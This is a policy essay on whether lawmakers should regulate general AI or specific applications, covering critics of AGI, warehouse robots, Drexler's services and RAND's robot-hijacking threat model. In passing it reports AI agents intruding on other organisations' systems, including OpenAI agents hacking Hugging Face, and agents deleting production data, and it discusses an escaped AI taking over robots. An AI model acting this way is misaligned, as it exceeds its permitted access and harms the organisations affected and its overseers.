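Chatham House, a London policy institute, made a similar case in 2023, when ChatGPT was already popular. Many of the limits that Zysman, Nitzberg and Chatham House described do not apply to later systems.

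| Claim | Source | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI works only on well-specified problems | Zysman and Nitzberg, 2020 | Overtaken: one model can write software, draft contracts and operate a computer |
| AI cannot answer basic causal questions about a scene | Zysman and Nitzberg, 2020 | Overtaken for questions as simple as the ball and the cube |
| AI answers questions about a book by matching words, without real reading | Zysman and Nitzberg, 2020 | Hard to maintain: GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing on the AGI score |
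| AI works poorly outside its training data | Zysman and Nitzberg, 2020 | Much weaker: GPT-6 Astra solves research-level mathematics problems |
| Nobody has deployed self-driving cars at scale | Chatham House, 2023 | Overtaken in the cities where Waymo sells driverless rides |
| Language models make highly unpredictable errors | Chatham House, 2023 | Still true, though less often |

Zysman and Nitzberg limited their advice to "at least for now". Chatham House acknowledged that breakthroughs might be close, but it also wondered whether the AI boom, which in fact continued, was already in its last days.

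The claims about emotion and judgement are harder to check. If understanding grief requires having felt it, no test could show that a machine understands grief. That would make the claim of little use to a regulator, who needs to know what the machine will do.

In early 2025, critics of AGI-centred policy could also cite researchers' opinions. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) cited a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The researchers may still be right, because developers have changed their methods as well as scaling them up. But the survey predates GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, so a government should not use it today as evidence that AGI is far away.

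A legislator therefore can't dismiss general AI by pointing to the limits models had in 2020 or 2023. The legislator needs to consider the conceptual and institutional claims separately, because most of them would hold no matter how capable models became.

### Is general intelligence a usable idea?

Chatham House also criticized governments for commonly defining AI as computers doing tasks that ordinarily require human intelligence. This definition describes an ambition more than a technology, and it extends AI policy to any machine that someone might build one day. Chatham House thought it also led governments to give hoped-for benefits the same weight as harms that had already happened. For example, one national strategy observed that risk-assessment algorithms might make bail and sentencing decisions more consistent, and that AI in the justice system had implications for human rights.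 According to Chatham House, there was ample proof of the harms but only uneven evidence of the benefits.

Its remedy was to ask plain questions about any proposal, such as what type of AI it involves, who built it, and whether it is in use or only a concept. That is good advice for a ministry buying software, but a weaker objection to a law about future AI, because such a law, like a building code, is supposed to cover things that have not been built yet.

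Milton Mueller, who teaches public policy at Georgia Tech, rejects the concept of AGI altogether. His *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, treats AGI as an illusion that distorts digital governance and distracts from its real tasks. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI write this paper?* (2024) outlines an earlier version of the argument. Mueller attributed much of the urgency about governing AI to a belief in possible human extinction, which he traced to three fallacies: generality, anthropomorphism and omnipotence.

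Mueller denies that a machine could have an all-purpose intelligence like a person's. He may be right, but regulators can do without the concept, because GPT-6 Astra can attempt an enormous range of tasks whether or not a single quality called intelligence underlies them.

Much writing about AI deserves to be criticised for anthropomorphism, or crediting machines with human goals, desires and an instinct for self-preservation. But AI can be difficult to control even without these traits. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and we need not assume that they wanted anything in the human sense. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, notes that agents run by Anthropic and Meta have also intruded on other organisations' systems.

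Mueller makes a stronger case against omnipotence, the assumption that a machine that calculates better than people would therefore gain power over them. Even a brilliant plan for a factory requires money, permits, materials and builders. Anyone who predicts that a superintelligent system will take over the world needs to explain how it would get these resources. But regulators also worry about disasters much smaller than a takeover, and an AI system needs only an internet connection to do serious harm to a computer network.

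In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), 16 researchers, some of them at Google and Hugging Face, object to AGI as a goal for science. They list eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning. For example, a model may be called general because it performs many tasks, because someone could train it for any task, because it handles data it did not see in training, because it accepts many kinds of input, or merely because its performance surprises people. They add that most papers don't define the word even when their argument depends on it.

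The group describes six traps that talk of AGI makes worse:

- an illusion of consensus, when people share a word but not a goal
- bad science, because vague goals are hard to test
- the pretence that a goal is purely technical when it also involves political and ethical choices
- a "goal lottery", in which money or luck decides what researchers pursue
- "generality debt", meaning that people postpone hard decisions because a tool is flexible
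- the exclusion of other disciplines and communities

Salvaggio, one of the 16, applies the traps to politics. His example of false consensus is a podcast interview in which the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, discussed several definitions of AGI and settled on systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio remarks that this definition could apply to calculators. Generality debt is a practical problem too. If a hospital buys a chatbot "for staff" without deciding whether nurses may ask it about drug doses, it will have to decide later, perhaps after an accident.

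These criticisms would be just as valid if a company announced a fully human-level machine. They are a good reason to tie a law to specific capabilities, as *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends, rather than to the word "AGI", but they don't justify leaving general-purpose models unregulated.

### Who benefits from talk of AGI

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, focuses more on how the idea of AGI serves the people who promote it. The institute's *The AGI Mythology* (2025) describes AGI as "the argument to end all other arguments", a prospect so grand that its promoters can use it to justify almost any sacrifice. It cites Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who dismissed worries about AI's energy use because people are not set up to coordinate on climate change anyway. On that reasoning, the best hope for the climate is to build more data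 centres and let AGI find a solution.

According to AI Now, the promise of AGI keeps investors paying for larger models and gives governments an excuse to neglect the AI already affecting their citizens. It also encourages races between countries. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on general advances in AI, partly out of fear of Japan, and the program failed by its own standards. The rival is now China, and *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Sinha thinks this kind of language misdirects public concern and the law.

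Parts of AI Now's case are out of date. It dismissed FrontierMath as a test with a grand name that measures only a narrow skill, answering closed-ended questions. GPT-6 Astra has since solved nearly all of the benchmark's hardest problems. AI Now could fairly reply that success in mathematics doesn't show that AI can deliver the kind of results companies promise, such as a cure for cancer.

The institute's treatment of warnings about extinction is less convincing. It thinks they help the industry by making AI look all-powerful. Sometimes they probably do, but the Sanders–Casar bill is based on the same warnings and would send people to prison for building the product, which would not help the industry.

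AI Now is more persuasive about expertise. When people expect a machine that can do everything, they start treating the engineers who build it as authorities on medicine, schools and work. Nurses and parents know things about wards and classrooms that no AI developer does. Nurses have had to fight for a say in how hospitals use AI, and groups of parents have fought facial recognition in classrooms.

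### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have developed a version of the applications position that doesn't depend on AI being weak. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They call AI normal in the way that electricity was normal, since electricity transformed the economy over several decades while people stayed in control of it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warn that readers who came to agree with them because GPT-5 was disappointing might have misunderstood the idea.

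They separate the invention of a method from the products companies build with it, and both from the time people take to adopt those products and reorganise their work. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric generator until they had also redesigned their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers, which took about 40 years. Generative AI showed a similar gap in August 2024, when 40% of American adults used it but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. That share has probably risen since.

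The failure of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is strong evidence for regulating specific applications. Epic, a company that makes software for hospitals, sold the tool. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting sepsis from a doctor's decision to treat it. A trial on hospital wards found this fault, which a test of the tool's general abilities would have missed.

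Narayanan and Kapoor, like Mueller, distinguish intelligence from power. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more control over their surroundings, because they have better tools. AI is one of those tools, so the fair comparison is between AI alone and people using AI. They expect AI alone to do much better than people using AI in relatively few tasks that matter.

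To make this view testable, they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The second prediction covers only persuasion against people's own interests, so an AI that raised more money than a professional fundraiser would not refute it, because people often give to charity willingly. That result would still count against the broader idea that human persuaders are already close to the limit of how persuasive anyone can be.

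Narayanan updated the argument in a July 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). His team had compared models that three leading companies released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose dramatically but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. If an agent always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, a company can limit it to those tasks, but if it succeeds 70% of the time and might fail at any task without warning, the company can hardly use it unsupervised.

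Narayanan concluded that, for now, an agent can be at most two of three things: general-purpose, automated, and fit for high-stakes work. If that is right, a general-purpose model doing high-stakes work will have a person in charge of it, whom a medical or financial regulator can hold responsible. But this is only a limit on what works well, and an impatient company can still automate high-stakes work with an unreliable model. Narayanan mentions agents that deleted production data.

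He also said the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. Even then, he expects the outside world to slow progress, since a new medical treatment can need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials. METR published its estimate for Anthropic four months later. A doubling of the pace makes his condition matter more than it did in 2025, though it is not the discontinuity he had in mind.

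### Why sector regulators may do better

A specialist regulator knows which errors matter in its field. Zysman and Nitzberg contrast a mistaken shirt advertisement, which wastes a moment of someone's time, with a mistaken diagnosis. They note that the Securities and Exchange Commission can already review a department store's financial products but not its ordinary sales, and they think rules for AI should likewise vary by application. They also doubt that officials would learn much by inspecting algorithms, and they expect such inspections to require highly skilled staff and lead to endless lawsuits over intellectual property.

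Self-driving cars are a good example of sector regulation working. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. Local and federal authorities set standards, gathered evidence and could revoke licences, and they didn't need a theory of general intelligence to do so.

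Regulators have been slow to act on social media, which weakens the case for sector regulation. People can see a car crash and trace it to a manufacturer, but researchers still argue about which social harms come from recommendation algorithms. Sector regulation seems to depend on someone being able to see the harm and find out who caused it.

Narayanan and Kapoor want lawmakers to consider the task an AI is used for, rather than simply label whole industries "high-risk". An insurer might use AI to reject claims or just to turn scanned forms into text, and those two tasks may differ more in risk than insurance and another industry do.

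The institutional claim holds even if AI models improve a great deal. A medical regulator, for example, will still know more than an AI company about how hospitals treat sepsis. This makes the claim the strongest part of the case for regulating applications, at least for harms that occur inside a sector.

### One model, thousands of uses

The main objection to this approach is that a single model now serves thousands of uses, so some of its risks don't belong to any one sector. Zysman and Nitzberg recognized part of this problem in 2020, when they wrote that bias, privacy and surveillance recur across sectors, that a regulator in one field may underestimate them, and that someone would still need a general overview. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and acknowledge that when many products rely on one model, attackers can exploit its weaknesses in all of them, as computer worms exploited those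 in Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

Amodei would respond by regulating the developer. Narayanan and Kapoor think that licences and other limits on who may build powerful AI would leave the world dependent on even fewer models. They also doubt that a developer can prevent misuse. A request for a persuasive email could come from a marketer or a fraudster, and the model has no information to distinguish them, because the fraud lies in what the user does with the email. They would therefore rely mainly on downstream defences, such as spam filters, browser warnings and staff training, and would fight bioterrorism by restricting dangerous materials and equipment.

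Relying on existing defences is sensible for phishing, since they have had decades to develop. It is less reassuring when a new model suddenly makes an attack much easier. Every hospital and water company then has to prepare separately, while a safeguard at the developer might give them all more time to prepare, even if determined attackers eventually get around it.

The applications position is hardest to defend when a risk arises without any application. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's risks to arise mainly from deployment rather than development. The attack on Hugging Face involved no deployment, and AI that speeds up AI research is a similar case, because most of the activity takes place inside the developer. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Representative Lori Trahan's updated FRONTIER Act, released in November, lists recursive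 self-improvement as a new category of catastrophic risk.

Supporters of regulating applications can accommodate such cases without abandoning their position. Narayanan and Kapoor already favour transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents and legal protection for whistleblowers. They argue that these would help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology. Such duties can apply to a developer regardless of what its customers do. They would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, but they could have alerted officials to the breach sooner.

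Narayanan and Kapoor's case for sector regulators does not extend to weapons such as armed drones that find their own targets. They exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and dynamics of its own.

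## The case that specialised AI combined with robots is enough

Supporters of the combined-technology position agree with Zysman and Nitzberg that a machine can change a society without general intelligence, but they expect much bigger changes. They think specialised programs joined to robots could take over a large share of physical work. The plainest statement of this view is *Myth* (2026), a short article published in June by RethinkX, a forecasting group that studies how new technologies displace old ones. *Myth* replies to people who think their jobs are safe until AGI arrives.

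RethinkX argues that an economy needs particular tasks done, and that no single machine has to do them all. A robot that picks fruit only needs to be good at picking fruit. Companies could therefore automate much of the economy with narrow AI systems built into robots. AGI would speed this up and take it further, but in RethinkX's view "it is not the trigger".

The group often compares workers to horses. According to Seba, Dorr and Libby in *This time, we are the horses*, horses' share of private vehicle-miles on American roads fell from 95% in 1907 to less than 20% in 1922. Cars replaced horses because they carried people more cheaply, even though the cars of the time could not find their own way home or step over a fallen branch, as a horse can.

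RethinkX's argument conflates AGI with consciousness. It describes AGI as "fully sapient" and suggests that doubters are picturing a sentient machine, whereas most definitions of AGI concern only what a system can do. By those definitions, the group's own forecast ends in AGI. In *Teleoperation*, Dorr expects that by 2045 machines will be able to do almost everything a person can do, as well or better. Machines that capable would match people at most tasks, whether they were one system or thousands. The claim that disruption does not need AGI makes more sense for the years before then, when machines could do many jobs but not most of them.

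RethinkX also campaigns for the future it forecasts. Seba and colleagues call the disruption inevitable, urge national mobilisation, and think it rational for societies to spend "a non-trivial fraction of their entire GDP" on humanoid robots. They rely on a historical rule that disruption always follows when a technology cuts costs at least tenfold. Even if the rule is true, it applies only once robots can do the same work for a tenth of the price, and the dispute is about whether they will.

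### A warehouse job, task by task

RethinkX treats a job as a bundle of tasks, which machines take over a few at a time. It observes in *Why should we think about robots doing tasks instead of jobs?* (2026) that almost every job contains many tasks a machine could do, even though machines can do very few jobs completely.

Stowing, the reverse of order picking, is a good test of whether specialised AI and robots are enough. Amazon's warehouse workers take newly arrived goods out of plastic crates and squeeze them into fabric shelving units, which have elastic bands across the front to stop them falling out. They do this more than 14 billion times a year, and one warehouse can hold over a million different products. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks et al., 2025) describes how Amazon's robotics division divided up the job.

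| Task | Who or what does it |
|---|---|
| Take one item from the crate and check it for damage | A person |
| Keep the item until a suitable space turns up | A rack with 32 slots and a moving conveyor |
| Work out how much room each compartment has | Trained vision models that estimate depth and outline objects |
| Decide which item goes where | A matching program |
| Turn the item so that it fits | A small robot arm with a foam disc |
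| Hold the elastic bands open | A second robot with a hook |
| Make room and insert the item | A third robot, whose gripper has conveyor belts and a metal plank |

A person does most of this with two hands. The engineers preferred "specialized manipulators rather than fewer, generalized robots" because several machines can work at once and each is more reliable at its own task.

Deciding where things go sounds like the part that needs judgement, but the matching program can reduce it to arithmetic. For every feasible combination of item, compartment and movement, it estimates the stowing rate that would result:

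expected rate = p × (N + 1)/(T + t₁) + (1 − p) × N/(T + t₀)

Here N is the number of items the robot has stowed so far and T is the time it has taken. The next attempt succeeds with probability p, and takes t₁ if it succeeds and t₀ if it fails. Suppose the robot has stowed 100 items in 1,600 seconds, or 225 an hour. Putting an item straight into an open space works about 91% of the time and takes 11 seconds, or 18 if it fails, so the expected rate rises to 225.4. Pushing other items aside first works 67% of the time and takes 14 seconds, or 20 if it fails, so the expected rate drops to 224.3. The robot should fill the open spaces first. Pushing items aside is still worth trying when the alternative is to send the shelving unit away, since that also takes time.

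The system estimates p with decision trees, a fairly simple kind of machine learning. The engineers trained them on the robot's earlier attempts, and the system needs no information about what books are for.

In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people working on the same floor. One person feeds three robotic cells, so if each cell stows 224 items an hour, that person gets about 670 onto the shelves. That is nearly three times as many as someone stowing by hand, though it leaves out the staff who maintain the machines. The robots could therefore save a great deal of labour, even though they were slower, dropped or damaged some items and could not handle liquids. This is good evidence for RethinkX's claim about tasks, at least in a building that one company controls.

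### Remote operators

In Amazon's system, a person at the start of the conveyor does what the machines can't. RethinkX expects many such people to work remotely. When a robot gets stuck, an operator takes control through a headset and solves the problem, and developers can use a recording of the session for training. Dorr cites the precedent of Waymo, whose staff connect to driverless cars when the cars can't handle a situation. An electrician or a doctor might one day connect to a robot in a customer's house in the same way.

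Whether this saves labour depends on how often the robots need help. If each robot needs an operator for 6 minutes in every hour, one person can look after at most ten, and fewer in practice because some will get stuck at the same time. A robot that needs constant attention occupies one worker, so the work has only moved elsewhere. Dorr notes that the number of cars per operator is kept secret, so outsiders cannot check how much labour self-driving cars, the best-known example, save.

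RethinkX calls remote operation a bridge to full autonomy. The Robot Report, a trade publication, has published the opposite argument, that a robot that needs people to demonstrate every unfamiliar task is "essentially just a labor system". ABI Research's *Teleoperation Minimizes Risk for Physical AI Ventures* suggests that the gaps in a general-purpose humanoid's abilities may never fully close, because people want it to do so many different things. This is a more serious problem for humanoids than for Amazon's cells, which have only a few tasks and can return a difficult item to the rack.

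### How cheap is a copy?

Each human stower has to learn the job, whereas a company can copy a trained model to every identical machine. Hudson and colleagues found in a trial that the decision trees raised the stowing rate by about 7% compared with simpler rules. Amazon could in principle give every cell the same improvement overnight, although the engineers have to keep collecting new training data as they change the system.

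Seba and colleagues calculate that a humanoid robot that costs $200,000 over its lifetime and works for 20,000 hours costs $10 an hour. They forecast that the hourly cost will fall below $1 before 2035 and below $0.10 before 2045. At $0.10 an hour and with the same working life, the robot and everything needed to run it would cost $2,000 in total, which is extraordinarily low for a machine with motors, batteries and hands.

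The price per hour also matters less than the price per task. A $10-an-hour robot that works half as fast as a person costs as much per task as a worker who earns $20 an hour. RethinkX therefore proposes "tasks per hour per dollar" as the right measure. This measure is useful because the forecast is otherwise hard to test. RethinkX also predicts a brief period in which robots seem harmless to workers because they do jobs nobody wants and make existing workers more productive, so steady employment would fit the theory about as well as mass unemployment.

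The software for a stowing cell costs almost nothing to duplicate, but the cell itself is a large collection of racks, rails and robot arms that can only stow. To automate laundry, engineers would have to design another machine. RethinkX avoids this expense by assuming humanoid robots, which have the right shape for many jobs and, it says, can be retrained with a software update. But a robot that can switch from stowing to laundry needs software for both, and the more jobs it can switch between, the less narrow the whole system is. The stowing cell is therefore much stronger evidence that narrow AI can do a job than that it can spread through the economy as fast as RethinkX expects.

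### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed a more general theory of how limited systems could together become powerful. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to the habit of picturing advanced AI as a single agent with its own goals, and preferred to think of AI systems as providers of services, such as translating a text or recognising an image. AI research also consists of tasks, so researchers could automate more and more of it and produce new services faster. Eventually the services would cover almost everything a general agent could do. He called this "comprehensive AI services", and in the slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he wrote that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI.

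An AI service can draw on broad knowledge and still have a limited task. Drexler's example is a translation system that has learned psychology, history and chemistry because they help it translate well. It only turns one text into another, and its task ends when the translation is done. He thought such a system could translate better than any human without having plans for the world.

To explain how someone would find the right service, Drexler imagines a space of all possible tasks, in which similar tasks are close together and each service covers an area like a tile. A computer can represent a task and a service as two long lists of numbers, or vectors, and calculate how closely they point in the same direction:

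similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and usually close to 0 for two random vectors in a space with many dimensions. A request to find cracks in photographs of a bridge might land near a service that finds cracks in pipes, which could do the job after a little extra training. If a request falls into a gap between tiles, a slower and more expensive service develops a new one to fill it.

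Drexler expected specialised AI to prevail for the same reason that companies have departments. A chemical company needs organic chemists, accountants, mechanical engineers and people who deal with customers. They can learn their trades separately because each trade depends little on the others, and merging their daily work would bring little benefit.

Drexler's description of the technology is out of date. In 2019 he could write that AI systems were obviously specialised, and that it was difficult to imagine what it would mean for a single system to generalise across all human knowledge. Large language models now do something close to that. GPT-6 Astra, for example, can attempt chemistry, accounting and letters to customers. Drexler also argued that AGI agents would offer "no compelling value" beyond what services provide. But companies now sell agents that work on their own for hours, so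 customers evidently see some value in handing over a whole project.

Drexler's central point, that an organised collection of systems can have broad ability without having a single will, does not depend on those claims. It gives RethinkX only limited support, because Drexler concludes that a well-integrated and extensible set of services is general artificial intelligence. A government that accepted his theory could stop worrying about whether any one program was general, but it would still have to plan for general AI. It would also have to ask what people would do with general AI, which Drexler considered the harder question.

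### Radical change without human-level AI

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, assess a technology by its effects rather than its resemblance to human thought. They call a technology transformative if it causes practically irreversible change, meaning change that no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. They then consider how many parts of life the technology affects and how extreme the effects are.

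"The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence" distinguishes three levels of change that AI could bring. "Narrowly transformative" AI would have an effect comparable to that of nuclear weapons, which permanently changed war but affected few other parts of life directly. "Transformative" AI would change nearly everything, as electricity did. "Radically transformative" AI would bring change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, which is what most other writers mean by "transformative AI". According to the paper, AI that already existed could become narrowly transformative just through wider use, for example in mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

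Radical change could come from a single system with human-level intelligence, or from many separate services that together perform most economically relevant tasks. The industrial revolution gives some support to the second possibility. Historians do not agree that any one invention caused it, and it seems to have come from a cluster of technologies and the social conditions around them. AI could produce a similar cluster, including language processing, computer vision and robotics.

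This is a good argument that radical change is possible without human-level AI, though Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone did not set out to estimate how likely it is. One of the two technologies they thought might have effects as broad as electricity's was the language model, which kept improving as developers made it larger and has since become the main example of general-purpose AI. General-purpose models could therefore cause much of an enormous change in society before AGI, a possibility that a simple choice between narrow AI and AGI leaves out.

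### AlphaFold and the automated laboratory

AlphaFold is RethinkX's best example of what a narrow system can do. A protein is a chain of amino acids. Their order determines the shape the chain folds into, and that shape affects what the protein does in the body. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order. John Jumper, one of its creators, told Science Friday that it is "specially trained just for this task" and is not exactly like a chatbot. Before AlphaFold, he said, finding a single structure could take a PhD student a year or more and cost perhaps $100,000.

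According to RethinkX, AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of nearly all of the 200 million proteins known to science. At Jumper's figure of $100,000 per structure, determining that many by experiment would cost $20 trillion. A prediction is not as good as a careful experiment, but no university or government would have paid for that many experiments. AlphaFold can only predict molecular structures, yet its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

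AlphaFold has no body, and it depends on scientists to choose a protein and know what to do with the predicted structure. An automated laboratory could take over part of their work. A biological design model proposes molecules that may be useful, robots make and test them, and another program uses the results to improve the next proposals. None of these parts has to be general. A chapter of *Reframing Superintelligence* describes biomedical research of this kind, in which diverse AI systems automate and coordinate different tasks while people supervise. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think that automating substantial parts of science could accelerate it on a scale comparable to the industrial revolution.

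A weakness of the loop is that someone has to choose a property the robots can measure, and the system will then pursue that property and may ignore everything else. Zysman and Nitzberg's worry about telling "that's odd" from "eureka" applies here, because a program that is optimising something else will treat a useful accident as a failed test. A person could also choose a harmful target, and neither the design model nor the robots would need general intelligence to pursue it.

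General-purpose models could also do some of the scientist's work, by suggesting what to test and interpreting unexpected results. Web Directions' *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* discusses Jumper's move to Anthropic. One career move proves little, but laboratories can use both specialised and general-purpose AI.

### RAND's warning about general AI in capable robots

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND Corporation paper by Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), also says governments should prepare for combinations of AI and robots, but its main concern is a combination that includes AGI.

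The argument begins with the fact that robots run on software, so anyone who controls the software also controls the body. The harm they can do depends on what the body can do. A hacked humanoid is more dangerous than a hacked robot vacuum cleaner because it can move around a building and use its hands. Many robots may share a vulnerability, so an attacker who finds it could take over many of them. AGI would make it easier to hack and control robots on a large scale. The attacker could be a criminal, a hostile state or an AI system that has escaped human control.

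Vermeer and colleagues at RAND consider the worst combination to be high mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing power to run an AGI model. If millions of people owned such robots, a single update or hack could give an adversary control of the robots, which would far outnumber the officials responsible for public safety. The team expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings and would place few restrictions on robots that specialise in one task.

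A skilled team with ordinary tools might be able to take over a fleet of identical robots without AGI. Getting each robot to do something complicated in an unfamiliar place is much harder. Without AGI, it would take either a remote operator for every robot or software written for that place. AGI would make the greatest difference to this second task, which is why RAND's argument is strongest for large-scale attacks.

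In its September 2025 paper, RAND noted that experts disagreed about when AGI would arrive. They now disagree about whether it has arrived, but the digital part of the threat is less hypothetical since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The physical part depends on how capable robots become and how many people buy them.

RethinkX and RAND both describe humanoid robots that can learn a new job through a software update. RethinkX is enthusiastic about this, and Seba and colleagues point out that a country could turn its robot workers into soldiers overnight. RAND worries that hijackers could send updates too. A hijacker would have little use for a stowing arm that can only travel along a rail in front of some shelves. RAND's argument is therefore a reason to prefer many kinds of specialised machines to fewer kinds of general ones, even if the specialised ones cost more to develop.

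Vermeer and colleagues at RAND exclude robots that an enemy country builds and sends to war, so their argument does not show that specialised AI is safe in weapons. Such a weapon may need no AI beyond a narrow image-recognition model.

### Does joining the parts take general intelligence?

A critic could accept every narrow component in Amazon's system and still say that the hard part is making them work together. Experience from a robotics competition supports this view. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, 2016) surveyed the 26 teams that had tried to build a robot to pick goods from a warehouse shelf. The competition showed how hard it is to make a whole robotic system work, and how important it is to combine planning ahead with quick reactions.

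The stowing system still has trouble when one machine depends on another's work. On 4.8% of stows, the robot with the hook fails to clear the elastic bands completely. The main arm goes ahead anyway because about 60% of these attempts succeed, but they account for 19% of the cases in which something falls on the floor. An experienced worker would see the band in the way and move it. Amazon's engineers are instead developing another narrow model to decide when the arm should stop.

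The general intelligence in this system belongs to the engineers, who noticed the problem with the bands and invented the plank. *Stow* has 37 authors, and its results came about ten years after the first picking challenge. After that work, the system could run without the engineers for most of the day, and Amazon could build more cells without repeating all of it. Joining the parts does seem to require general intelligence, but mostly during design.

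This answers the objection for a large warehouse company, which can spread the cost of ten years of engineering over billions of items, but not for the millions of smaller tasks that could never earn back that cost. General-purpose AI might lower the cost by writing the software and diagnosing failures, as it already does much of the programming at AI companies. Narrow robots could then do the work, but their rapid spread would depend on general AI for the engineering.

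Unusual situations make the problem worse. Sexton (2025), in *Are Robots the New Chatbots?*, calls them "fat tails", meaning events that are individually unlikely but that a machine will almost certainly meet during a long working life. A robot that handles 200 items an hour will meet a one-in-10,000 problem about every 50 hours. Sexton points out that a slow, light humanoid is less dangerous than a car when something unexpected happens. The robot still has to finish the job, though, or call someone who can. Amazon deals with much of this by screening out unsuitable items and sending failures back to the rack, but private homes have no such arrangement.

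### Are the robots' controllers still narrow?

The other objection is that the robots in this argument may not be using narrow AI. Sexton reported in May 2025 that the latest ones used vision-language models, which combine a large language model with a system for processing images. RAND's paper also describes robotics foundation models, which developers train on several kinds of data in the hope that robots will improve with scale as language models did. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. A robot that folds laundry using a model trained on much of the internet is poor evidence that narrow AI is enough.

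Amazon's research on picking supports both sides. In *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success*, Wang, van Baar and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a robot with suction cups would lift an item from a pile. They first used vision models already trained on general collections of images, without changing them. A simpler program that used features chosen by human experts did significantly better.

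The team then trained a vision model on 343,000 images from Amazon's operations. They hid parts of each image and made the model reconstruct them, so it learned what piles of goods look like. Next they trained it on about 275,000 real attempts to pick something up, each recorded as a success or failure. This version beat the experts' program. Most of the benefit from the first stage remained even when the model saw only 1% of the available images.

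Specialised training clearly mattered, which supports RethinkX's case. But Amazon adapted the successful model from a general vision model, taking its initial parameters from a public model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of varied, labelled pictures. The method is also practical at a large scale. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (2025) reports an evaluation of learned package picking over two million robotic attempts. Even the stowing team, which uses hooks and planks, suggests that a large language model could help set the gripper's force for each item.

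Whether such a system counts as narrow depends on whether one considers its use or its origin. Amazon's picking model is narrow in use, because it does a single job, but partly general in origin. A humanoid that could learn any household task from spoken instructions would be general in use as well, even if it fell far short of AGI. RethinkX's literal claim holds, because neither machine has to match people at most cognitive tasks. But this does not support the broader suggestion that governments can leave general AI for later, because robots built on the same general-purpose model would share its faults, as hospitals and banks that rent the same language model do.

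## What the tests of GPT-3's reasoning showed

If robots, hospitals and banks all relied on one model, they would share its errors of reasoning. For several years GPT-3, a model from 2020, was the usual evidence that language models could not reason reliably, and policy papers that favoured regulating applications cited its limits. GPT-3 is now obsolete, but the dispute over it is still worth following because people who test newer models can make the same mistakes. They can treat one good answer as proof that a model has a dependable ability, or one bad answer as proof that it lacks the ability.

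"GPT-3" also refers to more than one model. OpenAI trained later versions further, including text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Some of the best-known results from 2022 come from these later versions, so those results do not show what the original could do.

### OpenAI's own results

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3 and tested it mainly by few-shot prompting, in which the tester types in solved examples, usually 10 to 100, and then an unsolved one. In one-shot prompting the model gets a single example, and in zero-shot prompting it gets only an instruction.

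For arithmetic, the team generated 2,000 random problems of each kind and accepted only exact answers. For the other tests, the table compares GPT-3 with guessing, models specially trained for the task, or people.

| Test | GPT-3, few-shot | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | 100% | |
| Adding three-digit numbers | 80.2% | |
| Adding or subtracting four-digit numbers | 25–26% | |
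| Adding or subtracting five-digit numbers | 9–10% | |
| Multiplying two-digit numbers | 29.2% | |
| Deciding whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 49.4% | Guessing: 50%; best specially trained model: 76.1% |
| Adversarial inference, hardest round | 40.2% | Guessing: 33%; best specially trained model: 48.3% |
| Analogies from a college entrance exam | 65.2% | Average applicant: 57% |

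In the inference test, the model classifies a second sentence as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither. The test is adversarial because its makers selected questions that earlier models got wrong. GPT-3 scored 36.8% and 34.0% on the first two rounds, little better than chance.

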